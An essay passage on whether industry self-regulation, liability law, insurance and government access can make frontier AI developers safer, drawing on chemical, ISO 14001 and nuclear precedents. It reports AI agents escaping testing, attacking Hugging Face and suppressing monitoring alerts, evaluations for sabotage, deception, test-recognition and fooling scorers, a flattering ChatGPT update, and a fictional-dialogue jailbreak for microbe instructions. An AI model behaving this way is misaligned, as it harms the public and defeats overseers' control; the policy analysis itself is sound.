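Stricter rules make a label more valuable, but fewer firms will accept them. A programme that cuts pollution by 100 tonnes at each of ten firms achieves half as much as one that cuts it by ten tonnes at each of 200. But customers can't use a label that every firm has to tell which firm is best. Potoski and Prakash add that outsiders may punish a firm for staying out without rewarding it for joining. This may already be true in AI, where most of the large American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership can't help a buyer choose between them, but a developer that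 left would face questions about why.

### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

The main American chemical industry association started Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

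American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could check what members did. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large companies with about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and product.

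Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. So were companies that polluted more than others of their size in the same line of business. This looks like adverse selection, although these companies also had the most to learn. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress, but weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

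The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990. But the faster progress came from non-members, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members.

Dirtier firms may join a programme because they find pollution hard to cut, and this would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the problem by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there probably comes from membership. (This assumes that Dow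 doesn't simply copy the cleaner technology from one plant to the other.)

A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership. Its main estimates were consistent with anything from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% on average, about four times the average plant's annual reduction of 4%.

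The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

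The same programme prevented accidents but left pollution no better, or even worse. A likely explanation is that an explosion stops production, injures staff and puts the whole industry in the news, while slightly dirty air does none of these. An AI partnership may likewise do more to prevent spectacular failures than harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular company.

### ISO 14001: a programme with outside audits

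The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for world trade, launched the ISO 14001 standard in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan for managing them and decide who is responsible for each part. It does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. A facility can declare its own compliance, but ISO strongly encourages certification by outside auditors, who renew it every year. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

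In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified facilities obeyed the law better than others. They studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified by December 2001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each one as breaking the rules. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, they estimated how likely each facility was to join based on its earlier record, size, emissions and surroundings.

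They estimate that certification cut the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 7% of the year, or 25 days. The simple averages are much closer, at 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a gap of only four days. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the correction for which facilities joined, and its accuracy depends on how well they modeled that choice. Joining was also associated with better compliance in all of the several other statistical methods they tried.

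The regulators and plant managers Potoski and Prakash interviewed often said that the outside audit stopped facilities from shirking. The studies don't establish that audits explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care did not, because the ISO 14001 study measured compliance with the law and the Responsible Care study measured pollution. A factory can obey every rule and still pollute heavily. Potoski and Prakash also don't claim that the certificate would work if the law behind it were weaker. Facilities that the government inspected more often were more likely to join.

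All nine regulators interviewed recognised ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. One plant manager reported flying an ISO 14001 flag outside the facility, but another doubted that most consumers had heard of the standard. An AI safety certificate might similarly matter more to regulators and large business customers than to people who use a chatbot at home.

Responsible Care later began requiring independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

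### INPO: chief executives who answer to each other

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rees's (1994) book-length case study, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how safety changed afterward and treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's government regulator, also attributes their support of INPO to this belief in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

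Suppose the staff at one plant routinely skip a safety check. INPO sends a team to the plant that includes experienced people from other companies. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, call these visits "intrusive". Operators help develop the standards for the visits, but INPO has the final say. If the team notices the skipped check, INPO records an "area for improvement" with its causes and works with the plant to correct it, as INPO executive Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also reports on events at one plant so that the others can avoid them.

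INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade, which it keeps confidential. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, however, INPO shows the operators' chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst in a closed session at its annual conference. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, and the heads of weak plants must tell the others how they will improve, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports. Chief executives would probably find this pressure from their peers harder to ignore than a safety manager's memo.

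A bad grade can also cost money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the pressures that make INPO work. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and that American law in effect makes the operators each other's insurers. The other operators would therefore share the cost of an accident at the weak plant.

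If all this fails, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO cannot close a plant, but a chief executive who defies it risks an inspection by the commission, which could order a shutdown.

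The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Every American nuclear operator belonged to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care, and can't easily separate INPO's effect from that of new regulations or better equipment. Much of the praise for INPO also comes from people who ran it or worked for its members. Operators had a financial reason to improve too, so some of the improvement might have happened without pressure from other chief executives. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

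### How far AI resembles nuclear power

The best reason to think INPO's methods could work for AI is that there are few leading developers. The chief executives of the six companies that signed the White House Accord could meet around one table. A small group is also more likely to have a member that cares enough about the shared reputation to contribute more than its share. But INPO covered every nuclear plant in the country, whereas the Accord leaves out several large developers, so an accident at a company outside the group could still harm every company in it.

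A joint body also has to find out when something goes wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases, all noticed and reported by somebody, in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring. If a model tries to deceive its testers, or gives one user useful advice about a weapon, people outside the company may never hear of it. Researchers could expose Responsible Care's weakness because the law made factories count their emissions. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so a joint programme could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it.

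Secrecy is a greater obstacle to copying INPO's inspections in AI. An engineer who inspects another nuclear plant might learn a better way to maintain a pump, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods could learn how to take Anthropic's customers. Knowing how a company trained its model may help an inspector judge whether the model is safe, and may also help a rival build a better one. So although the commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico called a chapter of its report *Safety is not proprietary*, some safety knowledge in AI is proprietary. INPO's reports on accidents and near misses would be easier to copy, because a developer can describe a new kind of attack without revealing how it built the model.

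Nuclear operators also had less reason to fear each other than AI developers do. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between them. A chief executive at the bottom of INPO's ranking was embarrassed, but the company did not lose a large share of its customers. AI developers sell to the same businesses and could use a competitor's low ranking to win customers. They might therefore refuse to be ranked, or insist on a ranking too vague to embarrass anyone.

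It is less clear whether one developer's accident would hurt the others. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. But suppose that, in the example of the six developers, customers leave the company that had the accident and bring each of its rivals $4 billion of profit. Each rival still loses $3 billion through new restrictions but ends up $1 billion ahead, so it has no financial reason to help that company avoid the accident. The company itself has more reason to be careful, because it also stands to lose its customers.

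Whether an accident at one developer hurts or helps its rivals probably depends on the size of the accident. Customers who get bad medical advice from a chatbot can switch to another one, but if a model helps to cause an epidemic, governments may restrict every developer, leaving few customers to win. The shared-reputation argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where ordinary market incentives are weakest. Developers could have good reason to cooperate on preventing such disasters even while they compete in other areas.

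INPO's supporters have made a similar case to another competitive industry, oil. Two INPO leaders presented its model to the oil spill commission in August 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. An executive made the plausible but untestable argument in Claims Journal that, with a strong body like INPO, oil companies would have shared the lessons about well pressure long before the BP accident.

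Less encouragingly, chemical companies created Responsible Care only after Bhopal, and nuclear operators created INPO only after Three Mile Island. By then, they had seen what one firm's accident could do to the rest. AI developers have had only a milder warning, from their models' break-ins in 2026. Until an accident threatens to close the whole industry, each developer may go on believing that the next accident will happen at another company.

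## How law, insurance and government access reward joining

A safety promise can be worth money to a company even if no customer hears of it. Legislators may drop a bill that the promise makes less urgent, judges may accept an agreed practice as proof of reasonable care, insurers may charge less, and a government may let a model go on sale sooner. But some of them can also use the promise against the company.

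### Doing enough to keep a law away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of industrial pollution, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett analysed how much firms need to do to prevent a law. In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Citizens will pay for a campaign only if the law would improve enough on what firms already do, so firms can prevent the campaign by voluntarily making most of the improvement a law would bring.

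Suppose a law would give the public $30 million worth of safety and cost the industry $20 million, and campaigners would have to spend $10 million to get it passed. The net gain would be $20 million, so they campaign. But if the industry volunteers measures that are worth $21 million to the public and cost $12 million, the law would add only $9 million in benefits, less than the campaign would cost. The industry saves $8 million, and the public is $1 million better off than under the law because nobody had to pay for a campaign.

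How much an industry has to promise depends on how hard it is to pass a law. If a campaign for the law cost $25 million, the industry would need to volunteer measures worth only a little over $5 million to the public, and if the campaign cost more than $30 million, it would not need to offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which presumably made a campaign easier to organise.

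In *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in July 2023 that AI companies' promises to the White House might "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would feel less need to rush. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, though it might not have passed one even without the promises.

Federal policy in 2026 fits the model in one respect. The government wasn't threatening to legislate when six companies signed the White House Accord, so the model predicts a promise that demands little of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's measures in some form, or had already promised to.

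The states were a greater threat. Trump warned them in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A promise to the White House doesn't bind a state legislature. Only *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could stop all fifty states from regulating AI.

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed such a law in June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to be audited twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according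 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected.

The Accord didn't persuade Congress to ask for less. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three proposals, one from Trahan, that would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The break-ins by AI agents that summer had probably increased support for a law more than a promise could reduce it.

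Preventing regulation is also a weak reason for any one company to join, because if the law is never passed, companies that didn't sign escape it too. And a company can drop its promise once the threat of regulation has passed, whereas a factory that has installed a pollution filter will probably keep it. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

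Wildeford also thinks voluntary promises can make a law more likely. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal rules. Once companies have shown that a practice is workable, legislators can require it with less fear of doing harm.

### When a promise becomes evidence

People who are harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. They must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In theory, a precaution is reasonable if

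$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is its cost, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss from that accident. Suppose a more secure test environment costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by three percentage points. It prevents $3 million of harm on average, so a developer that does without it is negligent.

Courts rarely have such exact numbers. Trout notes that in practice they mostly compare what a company did with the best practice in its industry. This gives joint promises some legal force. If most developers isolate their test environments because they promised to, and experts agree that they should, a court can treat isolation as part of ordinary care. A developer that never promised to isolate its test environments may then lose a lawsuit for not doing so. Wildeford cites *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which van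 der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe how developers might face such lawsuits. In one of their examples, a company's AI creates a computer worm that does widespread damage.

A careful company therefore has a reason to turn its own practices into the industry's standard. It gets a defence if something goes wrong, and its rivals have to spend money to catch up. Developers as a group, however, have an incentive to keep the industry's standards low, because that limits their liability. But courts can rule that an industry's standard is too low. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them.

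The defence is available to companies that follow the practice, whether or not they have signed anything. Signing therefore adds little protection, and the other side's lawyers can quote the signed document against the company.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack by hundreds of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but removed safeguards from those models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

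Bonta sued under California's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares, rather than for negligence. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply might help against a claim of negligence, where the court would ask what other developers did. It is a weaker answer to a claim of deception, because a company's statement can be misleading even if its competitors are no more careful.

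The financial risk depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation he proves. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 escapes, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million people who relied on a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it operates, and either could cost more than the penalties.

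Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, citing its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This might persuade other developers to publish less, but he also cites what OpenAI left out. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

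In a separate case that month, campaigners relied on the industry's warnings rather than its assurances. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as defendants. The groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. All five companies had signed the Accord only weeks before, but that didn't protect them from being sued.

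Neither case has established that a broken safety promise makes a developer liable. But the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep the promises they have made, and a cautious lawyer might already advise them to make vaguer ones in future. It is easier to prove in court that a company broke a promise to "monitor every test" than a promise to "monitor tests where appropriate".

### Safe harbours

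A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. The company knows in advance which standard will count, instead of having to hope that a court will find its care reasonable.

The European Union offers frontier developers something close to this. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess the risks of their most capable models and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the code is based on legal duties that the EU's AI Act has imposed since 2 August 2025 on any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market, with extra duties for the most capable models.

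Under the Act, a company that has signed the code can rely on it to show that it is meeting these duties, while other companies must show this some other way. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. From 2 August 2026, it can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, so a 10% reduction would save it €120 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

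Following the code gives a company only partial protection. It doesn't create a legal presumption that the company has obeyed the Act, as following a formal European standard would, and it doesn't stop people harmed by a model from suing. In 2025 Meta decided that the benefits didn't justify signing and refused, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Texas has a more conventional safe harbour, but it covers much less. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids, among other things, building AI intended to encourage suicide or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. Fines for a violation the company can't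 fix are $80,000 to $200,000. Few developers intend their models to encourage crime, so the defence is of little use to a company worried about a catastrophic accident.

Ohio went further in cybersecurity. Under a 2018 law, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against lawsuits that blame a data breach on its poor security. A similar defence for AI accidents would be a much larger reward for adopting a safety standard, but it would also be riskier for the public. If developers wrote the standard themselves, they would be deciding how little they had to do to avoid paying for accidents.

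California takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how it uses recognised standards and the industry's best practices, and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. One that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce best practices that companies agree on in partnerships if a developer commits to them in its framework, although the developer can still choose cautious wording.

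### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect a company, refuse coverage until the company fixes a fault, or charge less if the company takes more care. Suppose a developer pays a premium of $1 million a year and a safety practice would cost $150,000. A 20% discount saves $200,000, so the developer gains $50,000 by adopting the practice. A 10% discount saves only $100,000, so the developer won't adopt the practice unless it brings at least $50,000 in other benefits.

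The insurer can afford the 20% discount only if the practice reduces the claims it expects to pay by at least $200,000. The insurer also has to know that the developer follows the practice. A partnership could help with both by agreeing on a standard and checking that members meet it, as INPO does for nuclear plants.

But insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout concludes that the insurer's efforts are most likely to outweigh this effect for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Companies already have good reason to avoid frequent, smaller accidents that drive customers away. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, while cover for disasters such as leaks from underground storage tanks seems to have reduced them.

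Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. A specialised insurer also learns more about the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the engineers' findings. An insurer with no competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can use the results to win its customers.

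Clear liability helps too. Under negligence law, a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by discouraging higher standards, because low standards make it harder to sue any developer successfully. Trout therefore prefers *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

The AI industry meets few of these conditions. Existing policies probably cover most of the harm that AI has done so far, such as false information and copyright violations. But they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. Hardly any insurer covers developers against the worst accidents, so developers can't get a discount for preventing them.

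Trout's solution is to require each of the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The insurer would need a strong credit rating, and it couldn't be a *pure captive*, an insurance company that covers only the business that owns it. Otherwise, Google could pay premiums to its own insurer, and no outsider would have a reason to check Google's work.

The premiums and discounts would be large enough to influence how developers work. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, and a 20% discount would save the developer $32 million. However, Trout expects insurers would refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to help create a new insurer.

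Trout prefers a *mutual*, an insurance company that its customers own. Nuclear operators formed one called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they all gain when one of them prevents an accident and all lose when one is careless. If five developers owned a mutual in equal shares and one of them caused a $2 billion claim, the other four would lose $1.6 billion between them. They would therefore have good reason to inspect each other, and they could lend engineers who understand the technology to the mutual. If the developers failed to form one, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

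A mutual would be a partnership whose members pay for each other's failures, something none of the AI industry's joint promises has achieved. But it might struggle to set fair premiums. Trout finds that insurers price known risks reasonably well, even when data are scarce, but price risks badly when they have overlooked them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers suffered heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. AI could easily cause accidents that insurers haven't foreseen. Secrecy would also hinder a mutual, as it would INPO-style inspections.

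The available cover is also limited. Trout doubts that any company has more than $20 billion of accident and liability cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more, but argues that precautions against an insurable disaster should also make an uninsurable one less likely. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea, though it didn't fund the research. The plan depends on a law that makes developers buy the cover, so it doesn't give them a reason to join anything voluntarily today.

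### Early access for the government

The US government can reward or punish a developer more quickly than an insurer or a court can, because it can interfere with a model's release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

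Whether cooperation is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and giving the government early access would delay its release by 30 days, costing the company $150 million. If the government responded to a refusal by keeping the model off the market for 200 days, the company would lose $1 billion. It should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance of that response is above 15%. After the events of June, a developer could reasonably believe that it was. Officials can test a model while the company is still doing its own checks, so the delay might be much shorter than 30 days, and cooperation would then cost less.

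This threat is much more immediate than a bill that may never pass, so it probably does more to make developers cooperate, though it is less clear that it makes them careful. The government was still keeping the framework's details secret in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, a developer can't tell which safety work would help it get a model approved, or whether a good relationship with officials would help more. Anthropic had already lost government business for limiting how its models could be used, so developers had some reason to suspect that the government cared more about cooperation than caution.

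## How a joint promise becomes a practice in model development

A developer that has signed all the joint promises still has to train each new model, test it, decide whether to release it, watch how customers use it and deal with any problems. Partnerships can help at every stage, but the developer's own staff do the work and its managers make the decisions.

| Stage | What partnerships supply | What stays with the firm |
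|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples of attacks for the model to learn to resist | What the model learns from and what earns it a reward |
| Testing before release | Shared tests, attack methods and some outside testers | Which tests to run and how much outsiders may see |
| Release decision | An expectation that bad results can stop a release | Where to set the limit and whether the model has crossed it |
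| Monitoring after release | Warnings about new attacks and attackers | How closely to watch and whom to block |
| Incident response | Lessons from other firms' incidents | Containing the damage and deciding whom to tell |

### Before release

During training, a developer rewards the model for good answers, so the model's habits depend on what earns a reward. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update to ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes the company's later admission that adding the ratings weakened its main reward signal. Joint promises do not specify how much weight a company should give such ratings in training.

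Outside testers usually see a model only when it is finished or nearly finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines what evaluators could do if they worked inside the companies. They could test copies of a model saved during training to see whether it was becoming more inclined to deceive its developers, seek rewards or recognise when it was being tested. They could also check the AI systems that score the model's answers during training, because a model can learn to fool its scorer, and a scorer might help it hide its faults.

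During testing, the developer's control over access limits what an outsider can find. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The institute could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Faulty code may come from a mistake or from sabotage, and the reasoning can help a tester tell which.

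When the institute asked the models to distinguish its tests from real use, they did little better than chance. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that can't recognise a test can't behave well only when tested. But the institute warns that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be caught.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Giving evaluators more access won't by itself resolve those doubts. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in its title.

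Partnerships have the least influence over the decision to release a model. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to show that it reviews its models' safety and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company can meet this requirement without ever delaying a model, and the criteria give the other members no vote on its releases.

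The release date also matters less than it once did, because companies use new models themselves before selling them. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies have often not applied safeguards to this internal use. A model that writes code inside the company for three months before release can do damage there even if the company keeps every promise about public release.

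### After release

Once customers can use the model, the developer watches for misuse, often with smaller AI systems that scan conversations and flag suspicious ones. A partnership can describe a new attack to its members, but each company has to train its own system to spot it.

The company needs to know whom to tell if something goes wrong, for example if an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, finds a way out of its test environment. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse.

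- Information sharing means telling other developers about the weakness so that they can check for it. It is voluntary and works in both directions.
- Incident reporting means notifying a public authority that an event has met some agreed definition of an incident. A law usually requires it.
- Incident response means cutting off the agent, finding out what it did and repairing the damage.

The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff normally lead the response, and may bring in outside lawyers, forensic specialists or the government. The Forum recommends preparing by writing plans, rehearsing them and agreeing who will help.

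The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. If telling a rival about a near miss automatically created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would share less. With this separation, however, rivals may learn of a danger that the authorities don't know about.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers exchange most of their information about dangerous models through the Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

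The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leader by almost a year and still qualify for membership. Even so, the Forum's six members do not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord, or any Chinese company.

The Forum is a non-profit business association that says it does no lobbying. According to Siviq, a website that publishes the tax filings of American non-profits, it took in $2.0 million in 2024 and spent $1.03 million. That would pay for an office that arranges meetings and drafts agreements, but not for teams of engineers to inspect the members as INPO inspects nuclear plants. The AI Safety Fund, a related fund, pays outside researchers. According to Granted AI, a site that lists research grants, the fund's two rounds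 of awards were in November 2024 and December 2025.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. One example is a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse. Another is *data poisoning*, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
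- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

The main legal safeguard limits what members may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company may use a rival's report to test its own models, train them to close a known gap, improve its monitoring, plan for incidents, do safety research or write internal policies, but not to build a better product. The Forum's lawyers also designed the exchange to comply with antitrust law. On the technical side, the Forum says only that the system is secure and confidential and protects intellectual property.

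The limit on use is easier to apply to a document than to what someone remembers. An engineer who reads that a rival's model can plan a cyberattack from start to finish learns that such a model is possible, and may find it hard to ignore this when planning the next product.

### How a warning travels

Suppose company A discovers that people can get round its safeguards by presenting a request as part of a novel. In general terms, a report might travel like this:

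1. A's monitoring flags a user who obtained instructions for growing a dangerous microbe, a few lines at a time, as dialogue between fictional scientists.
2. A's staff reproduce the trick, block it on their own model and write a report that leaves out the user's personal details.
3. A's lawyers check that the report fits one of the three categories and gives away no commercial secrets.
4. The Forum's secure channel carries the report to the safety team at company B.
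5. B's staff try the trick 100 times on their own model, and it works 30 times.
6. They write artificial examples of the trick, train the model to refuse them and adjust the monitoring. The trick now works twice in 100 attempts.
7. They check that the model still helps real novelists, and then put the new version into service.

The Forum's list of permitted uses covers B's side of this, including training on artificial examples. But as the Forum describes the agreement, B does not have to act on a warning, and acting on one can mean blocking legitimate conversations. If B handles 10 million conversations a day and its new filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, it will annoy 10,000 customers a day. B might choose a weaker filter that annoys only 1,000 a day but lets the trick work in 10 of every 100 attempts.

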